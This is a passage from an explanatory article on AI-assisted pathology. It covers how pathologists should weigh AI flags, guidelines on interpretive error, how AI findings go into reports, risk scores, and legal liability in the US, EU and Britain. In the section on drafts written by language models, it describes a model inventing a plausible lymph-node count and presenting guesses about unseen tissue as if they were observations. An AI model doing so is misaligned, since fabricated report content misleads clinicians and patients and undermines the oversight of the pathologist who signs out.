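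If the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading, the probability stays at 6.5%. Real tools probably fall in between. Suppose the AI flags 85% of the patients the doctor has rightly flagged, but also half of those the doctor has wrongly flagged. The AI's flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.5, or 1.7, and raises the probability from 6.5% to only about 11%.

Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

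overlap = items of information that both use / all items that the AI uses

If a pathologist and the software each use ten features of a slide and eight are the same, the overlap is 0.8. Together they have used 12 features, but someone who treats the two opinions as independent counts 20. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, it can make a person less accurate with AI than without it, even when the AI's output is informative. More accurate software that draws on the same kind of information has roughly the same overlap, so its opinion is no more independent of the pathologist's. Amin and colleagues did not measure the overlap between real doctors and real software.

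A large experiment suggests that doctors make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history included the reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

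The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but by less than its accuracy justified. They also treated its predictions and their own readings as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. Their accuracy improved when the AI's prediction was very confident and worsened when it was uncertain. The AI dated from 2019, and accuracy was measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, so the results may not apply to current pathology tools. But the results support looking for new information before giving much weight to a second reading of the same image.

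Training is another source of shared errors. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train grading software on glands outlined by pathologists or on scores from pathologists' reports. Paige, for example, trained its prostate software on biopsies from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, using the hospital's reports as the correct answers. If pathologists tend to grade a certain pattern too high, software trained on their reports will probably do the same, and agreement between the two would then reflect a shared habit.

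### More independent evidence

Other evidence is most useful when it could reveal an error that the pathologist and the software share.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it shares with the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the image | Attention to an area the pathologist may have missed | The scan, the slice and the tissue sample |
| The glass slide or a new scan | A view without the first scan's faults | The slice and the sample |
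| Deeper cuts | New slices through the doubtful glands, if any of them remain | The sample |
| Immunohistochemistry | Proteins that the routine stain does not show | The sample |
| A colleague | Another trained judgment | The image, and sometimes knowledge of the AI output |
| PSA, MRI and history | Information from outside the biopsy | Usually nothing |

Immunohistochemistry can help show whether prostate glands are cancerous, but it doesn't determine the grade, which depends on the glands' shape. The usual way to resolve a disagreement about grade is to get another opinion on the same image, so there may be no clear answer.

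A colleague gives a more independent opinion before learning what the pathologist and the software concluded. Browning and colleagues let the second pathologist see both opinions because pathologists normally ask each other a specific question, such as whether a borderline cancer is 3+4 or 4+3, rather than request a full review. This saves time, but someone who already knows two opinions may find it harder to reach a third.

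Pathologists can also double-count the PSA level and the MRI scan. Doctors usually select men for biopsy because of these results, so a starting probability of 75%, based on the share of biopsied men who have cancer, already reflects them. A pathologist should raise that probability only if a man's results are more suspicious than usual for men who have a biopsy.

### When the software flags tissue that looks benign

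A laboratory needs a set procedure for disagreements between the pathologist and the software, or pathologists may check thoroughly only when they already suspect the software is right. The first step is to decide whether the disagreement matters. In Articulate Pro, pathologists could disregard a doubtful flag on one core if another core clearly contained cancer. They could also disregard a high grade that the software gave to tissue they did not consider malignant.

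If the flag could change the diagnosis of the whole case, the pathologist should look again at high magnification. Paige's tool marks only one point on each slide, so the pathologist has to re-examine the rest of the slide too. The pathologist should then check whether blur, folded tissue or debris could have caused the flag, and ask for a new scan if the image is poor. According to Zhu and colleagues, software can also pick out scans that may need repeating.

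Next, the pathologist should check that the case is within the tool's intended use. A flag on a kind of specimen the developer never tested is weak evidence, but the tissue still needs a second look. If the flagged area is plainly a benign mimic, the pathologist can keep the diagnosis and record why. If doubt remains, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry or deeper cuts, or ask a colleague for an opinion. Ordering stains after every flag would be wasteful, since at site A it would have meant staining 41% of the benign cases.

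Pathologists in Articulate Pro rarely changed a benign diagnosis because of a flag. The published counts for the second-read phase imply that the software flagged 24 cases the pathologist had first called benign. Pathologists changed only two of these diagnoses. The pathologists were specialists who had already worked up each case in full, so the probability of disease before the flag was likely well below 10%.

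### When the pathologist sees cancer and the software flags nothing

A missing flag may mean the software never analysed the slide. In Articulate Pro, some slides never reached the AI platform. The pathologist should confirm that the software processed every slide and that the scan includes all the tissue.

The tool's limits matter even more when it doesn't flag tissue that the pathologist finds suspicious than when it raises a false flag. If the pathologist suspects atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), or a cancer that was rare in the training slides, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the pathologist is wrong.

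If the tool should have recognised the cancer, the missing flag is a reason to check the diagnosis before sign-out. By the calculation above, the missing flag would lower a 99% probability of cancer to 85%, which leaves too much doubt for a diagnosis that could lead to surgery. The true drop is probably smaller if the pathologist can see unmistakable cancer, because most of the evidence behind the tool's likelihood ratio comes from other kinds of cases. Immunohistochemistry or a colleague's opinion can usually resolve the doubt. The pathologist should not withdraw a cancer diagnosis because of a missing flag alone.

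In the second-read phase, the software did not flag 11 cases whose final diagnosis was cancer or ASAP, and pathologists never withdrew a diagnosis because a flag was missing. But the final report was the reference standard, so these counts cannot show that the pathologists were right.

When the pathologist and the software disagree about grade, it is better to check every difference that crosses a treatment threshold than to check only large differences. Checking only large differences could save work, since the pathologist and the software differed by more than one Grade Group in just 26 of 281 cancers at the two hospitals. But three grade changes in the study could have affected treatment, and two of them began with a difference of a single group.

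Whatever the pathologist decides, they should record the reason, such as "basal cells present on p63", so that others can later tell a considered decision from an oversight. In Articulate Pro, pathologists did not settle four grade disagreements that the protocol required them to settle, and Browning and colleagues could not establish why.

### The 2026 guideline on interpretive errors

In *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), the College of American Pathologists updated its advice on reducing errors of interpretation, meaning wrong diagnoses from properly prepared tissue. Its two strong recommendations are that pathologists have procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors, and that they review cases in time to benefit the patient. Four statements of good practice also advise laboratories to document their procedures, monitor the results, act where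 agreement is poor, and use grading criteria that focus on clinically important differences and often have fewer steps.

The College's panel asked whether AI reduces errors, but none of the six statements mentions AI. The literature search ended in October 2024 (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026), so it could not include the Articulate Pro results. According to a commentator's blog post, *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026), the full text describes AI as promising for finding missed lesions and supporting grading, but still in need of validation and rules for its use.

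The procedure described above follows the guideline by settling disagreements before sign-out and leaving a written record that the laboratory can monitor. The College prefers to settle disagreements before sign-out because a later correction may come after treatment has begun or after the patient has read the wrong result. Articulate Pro ignored differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which fits the advice on clinically important differences and spared pathologists 18 adjudications.

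Articulate Pro falls short of the guideline on the choice of reviewer. Ideally, the College wants the reviewer to be independent and to have at least as much expertise as the first pathologist. A colleague who has seen both earlier opinions is only partly independent, and the software is not a substitute for an expert colleague.

The guideline also covers cases in which the pathologist and the software make the same error, which a procedure for handling disagreements cannot catch. To find these errors, a laboratory needs to review some cases in which the two agree, chosen at random or because the diagnosis is known to be difficult. The College found error rates from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the type of case and the method of review.

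Reviewing every case of a certain kind can reveal many disagreements with the original diagnosis. Soofi and colleagues (2015), whose study is part of the guideline's evidence, had experts re-examine all 502 breast biopsies of patients referred to their hospital. The experts disagreed with the original diagnosis in 21% of cases, and treatment changed for 3% of all patients. Referred patients may have more difficult biopsies than most, so the rate of disagreement could be lower in an ordinary laboratory.

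Dintzis and colleagues cite 52 studies in support of the guideline's first recommendation and 35 for the second, but most of the studies looked back at old cases, and the panel judged the overall risk of bias to be serious. They also warn that reviews add work, can delay reports and may cause tension between colleagues. Pathologists who are short of time may review cases only superficially.

### How often pathologists changed their answers in iSight

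Extra stains also require interpretation, and AI can now help with that. *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested software that interprets immunohistochemistry. Three fully qualified pathologists and five trainees each assessed 200 images, recording where in the cells the stain appeared, how strong it was and what proportion of cells it covered. They then saw the software's answers and could change their own.

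Half of the images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection whose expert labels served as the reference standard. The table shows what happened on these 100 images when a participant's first answer differed from the software's.

| Task | Disagreements | Participant adopted the AI's answer | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI | Accuracy of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of stain | 216 | 74 (34%) | 68% | 70% | 79% |
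| Strength of stain | 275 | 77 (28%) | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Proportion of cells | 329 | 70 (21%) | 52% | 56% | 68% |

In most of the remaining disagreements, participants kept their first answer. A few chose a third one.

Leiby and colleagues do not report how many of the changes were right, but the accuracy figures give some indication. The eight participants made 800 assessments for each task, so a rise of two percentage points in location accuracy means about 16 more correct answers. They changed 79 location answers in all. Corrections therefore outnumbered new errors, but the rise could have come from 16 corrections and no new errors, or from 47 corrections and 31 new errors. The same uncertainty applies to the other two tasks.

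Leiby and colleagues' figures show that the software alone was more accurate on all three tasks than participants who used it, so participants would have matched the atlas's labels more often by accepting its answer every time. Leiby and colleagues suggest that participants were anchored to their first answers and reluctant to change them. They nevertheless write that people and AI together performed better than either alone.

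But the comparison favours the software, because Leiby and colleagues trained it on more than ten million other images from the same atlas. It could learn how the atlas's experts usually label a borderline stain, while the participants had to rely on their own habits. Leiby and colleagues also accept that the labels are not a perfect standard. Judging the strength of a stain on a four-step scale is harder than deciding whether a prostate gland has basal cells, so these low accuracy figures do not mean that pathologists misread p63 stains as often.

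The other 100 images came from a Stanford University collection, and participants adopted the software's answer less often, in 18% to 21% of disagreements. These images had no reference labels, so nobody can tell whether the changes were right. Agreement between participants rose slightly after they saw the AI output, from an average kappa of 0.74 to 0.76. This is weak evidence that their answers improved, because all eight had seen the same suggestions, and a wrong suggestion could also have raised agreement.

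## Recording AI findings in the written report

A pathology report goes to the doctors treating the patient and often to the patient, and these readers need to know how AI contributed to the diagnosis. The laboratory also keeps an audit trail, a dated record of what each person and each piece of software did on the case. It needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct the case years later.

### What to put in each record

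| | In the report | In the audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name and version | Scanner, settings and any rules for ordering stains |
| Use | The task, such as cancer detection or grading | When the software ran and when the pathologist opened its output |
| Result | Whether it supports the diagnosis | The full output, including marked areas and scores |
| Pathologist's opinion | The final diagnosis | Any diagnosis recorded before AI, and each later change |
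| Disagreement | What the pathologist did about an important one | Every disagreement, who settled it and why |

The algorithm's version number may not be enough to explain why a biopsy had particular stains. Bailey (2026), a pathologist in Peterborough, describes a trial of Ibex's breast software at five British centres. In the second phase, the software ordered stains according to a fixed scheme before the pathologist opened the case. A quarter of biopsies still needed more stains. Bailey and the company later refined the scheme, and that share fell below 5%. Two similar biopsies could therefore have had different stains even though the same algorithm read both. The audit trail should identify the scheme. The report should also mention that the software ordered the stains, because a reader might otherwise assume the pathologist ordered them because of doubts.

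*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI that carries out several steps by itself, advises laboratories to record a stable model version for every result. A laboratory can use the version number to reproduce a result only while it can still run that version, so it should also store the output in case the supplier replaces the model.

The pathologist's diagnosis before seeing the AI output is worth keeping because it can be compared with the final report to show what the software changed. In Articulate Pro, Browning and colleagues could identify the 21 changed reports only because pathologists had locked their intended reports before seeing the AI output. In a concurrent read, where the pathologist views the slide and the AI output together, the laboratory can log only the time at which the pathologist opened the output.

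### Advice in the United States, Europe and Britain

In its 2019 teaching case on validation, the College of American Pathologists advises laboratories to state in the report when a tool without FDA approval contributed to the diagnosis. This is educational advice, not an accreditation rule. The sample wording states that the laboratory developed the test and determined its performance, and that the FDA has not approved it. This wording does not cover what the software found in the patient.

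The College's accreditation requirements deal mainly with validation and quality management. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026), a blog post written largely by ChatGPT, summarises the 2025 checklist. According to this summary, inspectors sample validation records and reports made from digital slides, and may examine how the laboratory resolves disagreements. Albert says the College's planned guide to AI will cover reporting, so more specific advice may follow.

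European advice is more detailed. *Practical consequences of the European union‑AI act for anatomic pathology laboratories* (Deman, Palmieri and colleagues, 2025) interprets the European Union's AI law for two professional societies and classifies most diagnostic AI tools as high-risk. Laboratories that use such tools have to tell clinicians and patients about them, for example through a statement in each report, a notice on the laboratory's website or consent forms.

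Deman and colleagues use the example of a tool that counts breast cancer cells containing Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. They recommend keeping the AI's count visibly distinct from the pathologist's, for instance by displaying it in a separate field of the laboratory's computer system. The pathologist must be able to override the count before it reaches the report. The laboratory should record significant discrepancies in its quality system and report them to the manufacturer.

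They also advise laboratories to keep records of AI use for at least six months, although the law does not define the records' content or format. Six months is too short for prostate biopsies. A man under active surveillance may have another biopsy a year or more later, and the pathologist may then want to know whether the software marked the same area the first time. Keeping the AI record for as long as the report would be safer.

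British bodies have published general principles. In its *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026), the Royal College of Pathologists described AI as an additional source of information and said that a comprehensive report requires a human expert to integrate the evidence. The College's *Specialty Advisory Committee on Cellular Pathology (SAC) Minutes* (2026) show that in June the committee was still discussing responsibility for AI-assisted diagnosis and how to keep guidance up to date.

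Two British arrangements could help in the meantime. *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes* (2025) tells English laboratories to make digitally reported cases easy to separate from those reported on glass. Labelling AI-assisted cases in a similar way would let a laboratory find every report that a faulty version of the software might have affected. The National Pathology Imaging Co-operative also runs a public register of AI pathology products, where a reader who knows a tool's name can look up its regulatory status and evidence. When the co-operative reviewed 26 authorised products, only half had public evidence of clinical validation.

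### Should the report mention an overruled AI output?

In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a survey about prostate biopsies, all the patients wanted a record of the AI findings. Of 130 patients, 110 wanted it to include every detail of the AI output, while 19 thought the pathologist's interpretation was enough. Most also wanted to know whether a second pathologist had seen the biopsy and whether that person had agreed, so they would probably want to know if the software had disagreed.

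Recording AI findings in the report also helps when a patient moves to another hospital. The report goes with the patient, but the new hospital may never see the first laboratory's audit trail. If cancer later appears where the software marked a suspicious area, the new pathologist could learn from a sentence in the original report which slide to re-examine.

The main argument against reporting every AI flag is that false flags are common. If reports had mentioned every flag at site A in Articulate Pro's second-read phase, about two in five men with benign biopsies would have read that software flagged possible cancer after a pathologist had ruled it out. Some would have worried needlessly or asked for another biopsy. Recording routine disagreements would also make reports longer and could make the diagnosis harder to find among minor details.

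Pathologists have the strongest reason to disclose a disagreement with the AI when it led to extra stains or a second opinion, or could have changed treatment. The report has to describe the stains anyway, and one more sentence can explain why the pathologist ordered them. A flag on folded tissue can stay in the audit trail. Pathologists could use this rule to leave out disagreements that embarrass them, so the laboratory should define in advance which disagreements to report and periodically compare the reports with the audit trail.

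### Three sample entries for one biopsy

Suppose a man's biopsy contains a Grade Group 2 cancer at the left apex (the lower tip of the prostate) and benign tissue everywhere else. The diagnosis is the same in each of these invented entries, but the AI's part in it differs.

If the AI agrees:

> AI assistance: Tool P, version 4.1, for cancer detection and grading. I recorded my diagnosis before opening the AI output. The output supports the diagnosis at every site and the Grade Group.

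If the pathologist overrules the AI:

> Tool P, version 4.1, provided AI assistance with cancer detection and grading. I recorded my diagnosis before opening the AI output. The output supports the diagnosis and grade at the left apex. It also marked a small area at the right base as suspicious, so I re-examined this area and ordered immunohistochemistry. Stains for p63 and high-molecular-weight keratin show basal cells around the glands there. This is benign atrophy, and my diagnosis at this site is unchanged.

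If the pathologist could not use the AI:

> AI assistance: none. Two scans of the left apex slide were out of focus, so I did not use Tool P for this case. I examined all slides under the microscope.

The first entry uses "supports" rather than "confirms" because the pathologist and the software examined the same image and could make the same error. The third entry is useful because a urologist who knows the laboratory uses AI might otherwise assume the software had checked the case. Entries like the third also let the laboratory count technical failures.

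### Risk scores that nobody can check by eye

ArteraAI Prostate and ArteraAI Breast estimate the risk that a cancer will spread to distant parts of the body. A pathologist can check a marked gland by looking at it again, but cannot check a risk score that way. The table uses figures from the FDA's reviews, as summarised by ChatGPT in Discoveries in Health Policy's *Major News* (2026).

| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Breast |
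|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Needle biopsy | Tumour removed by surgery |
| What the algorithm uses | Image only | Image, age, tumour size and lymph node status |
| Patients in the main study | 886 | 1,271 |
| Distant spread within 10 years | Low risk 3.3%, intermediate 6.6%, high 28.1% | Low risk 2.8%, high 16.6% |

Before releasing a score, the pathologist can check that the slide belongs to the patient and contains the tumour, that the scan is sharp, and that the tool supports the scanner used. They can also check that the patient is eligible for the test. ArteraAI Breast, for example, is for early invasive cancers that have hormone receptors but do not have high levels of the protein HER2.

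The breast tool's other inputs need checking too. Tumour size and lymph node status usually come from the pathologist's own examination, and someone has to enter them. If that person types 32 mm instead of 23 mm, the software will still return a plausible score, and no one could spot the mistake from the score alone.

These checks don't test the score itself. In its guideline on software that measures HER2 stains, the College of American Pathologists (2019) advised the pathologist finalising the case to check the analysed region, the marked-up image and the result by eye. The College no longer updates this guideline. A risk score can't be fully checked this way, because a pathologist can confirm that the software analysed tumour but can't tell by looking at the tumour whether its score should be 25 or 35.

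The report should give the score and the cut-off as well as the risk group, because a small change near the cut-off can reverse the result. The breast tool's cut-off is about 30. In repeatability tests, one specimen with an average score of 30.4 came out as low risk in 53% of runs and high risk in 47%. Two independent runs on that specimen would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.50), with one giving a ten-year risk of 2.8% and the other 16.6%. A laboratory that plans to repeat borderline scores should decide beforehand how it will combine the results, or it could choose the result it prefers.

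The percentages also describe groups of past patients, and the report should present them that way. The breast study's high-risk group included only 63 African American patients. Their estimated ten-year risk was 6.4%, compared with 20.1% for high-risk white patients, but the 6.4% estimate is very uncertain because only four of the 63 had a recorded spread. No patient in the study scored above 70, so the risk given for such a score comes from patients who scored between 50 and 68.

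The report should also not imply that the score shows which treatment will work. Artera's announcement *The first and only FDA-cleared digital pathology–based risk stratification tool* (2026) cites research on whether the model could help predict who benefits from chemotherapy, but the FDA cleared the tool only to estimate risk. A high-risk patient has a greater chance of spread, but the score does not show that chemotherapy would reduce that chance.

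### How this compares with a molecular test

Pathologists already sign out some results they cannot see under the microscope, such as those of molecular tests for mutations. They check that the sample is the right one and contains enough tumour, and that the controls gave the expected results. For the test itself, they rely on the laboratory's validation. The same approach suits an AI risk score, with the pathologist vouching for the specimen and the procedure and relying on validation as evidence for the score. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements*, by Furtado, Ikemura and colleagues, considers how the College's existing rules apply to machine learning in molecular cancer tests.

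But a mutation is either present in the sample or absent, and another laboratory can usually check for it with a different method. Nobody can check an individual risk score this way. If a man in the 3.3% risk group later develops distant spread, he may be one of the roughly three in 100 expected to. Only the outcomes of many patients can show that the scores are wrong. Gene-expression tests such as Oncotype DX, which also estimate the risk that breast cancer will return, are therefore a closer comparison than a test for a single mutation.

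In the United States, Medicare's administrators have questioned whether AI scores are laboratory tests. According to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, they proposed in July 2026 to take ten algorithmic analyses off the laboratory fee schedule, arguing that anyone with the software could perform them without a regulated laboratory. The blog objects that a slide image is a picture of the patient's tissue, and that staining and scanning can affect the result. If an outside company calculates the score, the pathologist's report should name the company and preserve its original result, as it would for a test sent to another laboratory.

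### Drafts written by language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft parts of the report. In *Generative AI Use in Non-Billing Purposes*, a webinar for the College, Hattab, Gondim and Bumgardner (2025) suggest that a model could summarise a patient's blood tests, scans, medicines and earlier biopsies before a pathologist reads a liver biopsy. They also suggest that it could turn dictated findings into a synoptic report, which lists the required items in a structured format.

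In one example, the pathologist dictates how deep a colon cancer has grown, the four lymph nodes it has spread to and the clear margins. A colon cancer report also needs the total number of nodes examined, which the pathologist doesn't mention. The model should leave that field blank. If it fills in a typical number instead, the sentence will read just as well as a correct one.

In another example from the webinar, a model compares a trainee's diagnosis of benign changes in a breast biopsy with a senior pathologist's diagnosis of cancer. It correctly classifies the disagreement as serious, then suggests that the trainee may have failed to recognise abnormal nuclei and relied too much on the benign background. The webinar slide shows only the two diagnoses as input, so these explanations are guesses about tissue the model had not examined. If a similar guess appeared in a diagnostic report,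 a reader could mistake it for an observation.

Even a low error rate per item can affect many reports. If a model gets each of a report's 20 items correct 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one draft in five would contain a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per item, it would be about one in 50. Some mistakes, such as a clumsy phrase, do little harm, but writing "left" instead of "right" could lead to surgery on the wrong breast.

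Citations make a draft easier to check but do not guarantee it is correct. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that MEREDITH, a system that supports its answers with verified citations, reached 94.7% agreement with experts. The review cautions that a model's written reasoning does not prove it interpreted the evidence faithfully.

The pathologist has to compare each line of the draft report with its source: the side and site with the request form and specimen label, the measurements with the slide, and the stain results with the stained sections. It is better to start from the findings and look for each one in the draft, because someone who only reads the draft may not notice what is missing. If the draft describes the AI's contribution, the pathologist should also check that description against the audit trail.

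Marilyn Bui, a pathologist who took part in a study of AI for pathology reports, argues in the College of American Pathologists' *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity* (2026) that to be useful, such a system must be accurate and also fit the way pathologists review and take responsibility for diagnostic information. Software could help by showing the source beside each drafted line and leaving unsupported fields empty.

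Hattab and colleagues also propose using language models to find errors in finished reports, such as a diagnosis for the right breast under a heading for the left. This could catch slips that a tired reader misses. But the model can detect only contradictions in the text it receives. If someone entered the wrong side at the start and the draft repeated it throughout, only a check against the specimen label or request form could reveal the mistake.

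## Who answers for the diagnosis in law and professional rules

The signature on a report shows who made the diagnosis, but it does not settle who is to blame if the diagnosis is wrong and AI contributed to the error. If a man's prostate cancer goes unreported, the pathologist may have read the slide carelessly. But the laboratory may also have installed the software without testing it on its own scanner, the manufacturer may have sold a defective version, or the hospital may have given one pathologist the work of two. Different people or organisations answer for each of these failures.

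| Responsibility | Who bears it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The individual diagnosis | The pathologist who signs out, and usually the employer, which pays for an employee's negligence | Calling an obvious cancer benign because the software did not mark it |
| Choosing and testing the tool | The laboratory director in the United States, and the laboratory or hospital in Europe | Using the tool with a scanner on which nobody has tested it |
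| The product | The manufacturer | Releasing an update that misses a common type of cancer |
| Staffing and working conditions | The laboratory or hospital, and in the United States also the laboratory director | Setting a workload that leaves no time to examine every slide |

One mistake can involve several of these failures. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) explain in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that an injured patient in England might sue the hospital trust as the doctor's employer, sue it directly for failing to provide a safe system of care, or sue the software's developer. The patient may need a costly investigation to find out which claim to bring.

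### The FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate

When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, it relied on the pathologist to catch the software's errors. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the software analyses the slide in the background while the pathologist examines the whole image and decides on a diagnosis. The pathologist activates the software's output only afterwards. If the pathologist has found no cancer or is undecided, and the software marks a suspicious spot, the pathologist looks again, starting at the mark. They can order stains or ask a colleague before making the final diagnosis.

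The FDA identified two risks, missed cancers and false alarms. According to its announcement, using the tool as an adjunct reduces both risks, as does evaluation by a qualified pathologist, who considers the patient's history and can order more tests. The tool's safety depends on people using it as the label describes, according to the decision summary. In a test without pathologists, the software called nine of 311 cancer slides benign and marked the wrong place on another eight. The FDA could accept such errors because a pathologist would already have examined the slide.

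The main evidence was a reader study. It is now of historical interest because hospitals have since tested the tool on live cases. Sixteen US pathologists, 14 of them generalists, classified 527 slides as "cancer", "no cancer" or, if they wanted more information, "defer". After classifying each slide, they saw the software's result for it and classified it again. The study counted "defer" as a positive result.

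| Average per pathologist | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides called benign (of 171) | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Benign slides called cancer or deferred (of 356) | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% |

Most of the improvement came from pathologists deferring on cancers they had first missed. The average pathologist corrected about 13 missed cancers, changing more than ten to "defer" and fewer than three to "cancer". Generalists gained 8.0 percentage points in sensitivity, and the two specialists gained 2.9. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than the overall gain of 7.3 points, because men usually have several cores taken, often with cancer in more than one, and pathologists in practice can order the stains that the study withheld.

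The study gives some support to the FDA's reliance on pathologists. After seeing the software's result, the average pathologist dropped a correct suspicion on fewer than one of the 171 cancer slides. But the summary does not include separate results for the slides the software got wrong, which would test whether pathologists catch its errors. The study also excluded slides with blur or folded tissue, and its pathologists had no urgent cases waiting.

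The FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, not how doctors practise, so a pathologist who opens the output early breaks no FDA rule. But the reader study did not test this use. A US laboratory that allowed it, as Articulate Pro did in its concurrent phase, would depart from the American label and would probably have to establish the tool's performance itself.

### Conditions that later tools inherit

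The authorisation also created a new category of device, and every later tool in that category must meet the same conditions. The regulation, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires the manufacturer to label the tool as an adjunct and instruct users to carry out a complete standard evaluation of the slide image. The manufacturer must also recommend training, disclose limitations in the data used to develop the tool, and describe situations in which it may fail, such as poor images or certain groups of patients. The label must restrict interpretation to the intended users and include instructions to apply safeguards such as quality control.

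Galen Second Read entered the market through this category in 2025. Under the FDA's clearance, a laboratory may not use the tool's output alone to make a diagnosis, rule out cancer or avoid a pathologist's examination. ArteraAI Prostate belongs to a different category because it predicts outcomes, but its conditions are similar. According to the FDA, a qualified pathologist must first diagnose cancer, then confirm that the uploaded image contains it and approve the report before release. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) compared four authorised tools, including one for cervical smears, and found similar limits on every label.

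Such labels also help manufacturers in court. Many US courts treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary", so a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If a pathologist skipped the full examination, the manufacturer can cite the label in its defense. FDA clearance by itself offers less protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue under state law over a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one. The FDA cleared Galen Second Read by the same route.

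### The laboratory director

The federal CLIA rules make the laboratory director responsible for the laboratory as a whole. The director must choose methods that can give results good enough for patient care, make sure that staff verify those methods properly, maintain quality control, and employ enough competent people. Directors can delegate these tasks but remain responsible for them.

A director who installs a prostate tool without testing it on the laboratory's scanner has failed, even if every pathologist reads carefully. The staffing duty also matters for AI, because the FDA assumed a full review of every slide, and a pathologist with too many slides cannot provide one.

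Professional bodies hold the individual doctor mainly responsible. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised that doctors remain accountable for the decisions they make with AI.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act begins with the manufacturer. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

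- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, here the laboratory or hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

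A grading tool that inserted its grade into the report without letting the pathologist change it would clearly fail Article 14. But the article is less specific than the FDA's label for Paige Prostate. It does not require the pathologist to record a diagnosis before seeing the output or to spend a minimum time checking it. Its emphasis on awareness may also have little effect, because AI errors can mislead even physicians who have taken a course on the subject.

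These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. EU lawmakers amended the Act through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Tools already on the market by the deadline come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a laboratory could still be using an exempt tool well after 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified which systems qualify for this exemption.

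The EU rules may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the medical device regulations the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time.

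EU data protection law already gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that human involvement has to be meaningful, which means the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A pathologist who approved every AI output without looking at the slides would not meet that standard.

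### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under product liability, a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. Holm and colleagues warned in 2021 that courts in some countries might not regard software as a product. The directive explicitly includes software and AI, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

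It also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm the patient suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect is likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects they introduce through later updates.

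The directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor was partly at fault. If defective software fails to mark a cancer and a pathologist carelessly misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This rule makes the "adjunct" label less useful as a defence in Europe than in the United States.

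But a wrong output does not prove a defect. If a manufacturer states that its tool finds 97% of cancers, and it does, a patient whose cancer is among the 3% it misses has been harmed by a known limitation. Holm and colleagues argue that strict liability is unlikely to help unless the errors are systematic or more frequent than those of similar systems. A tool that regularly missed cancer in men who had received hormone treatment would be easier to challenge than one that missed cancers without any pattern.

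National law, not the directive, still governs negligence by pathologists and hospitals. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Britain

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to meet stricter requirements in Great Britain for monitoring devices in use and reporting serious incidents. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

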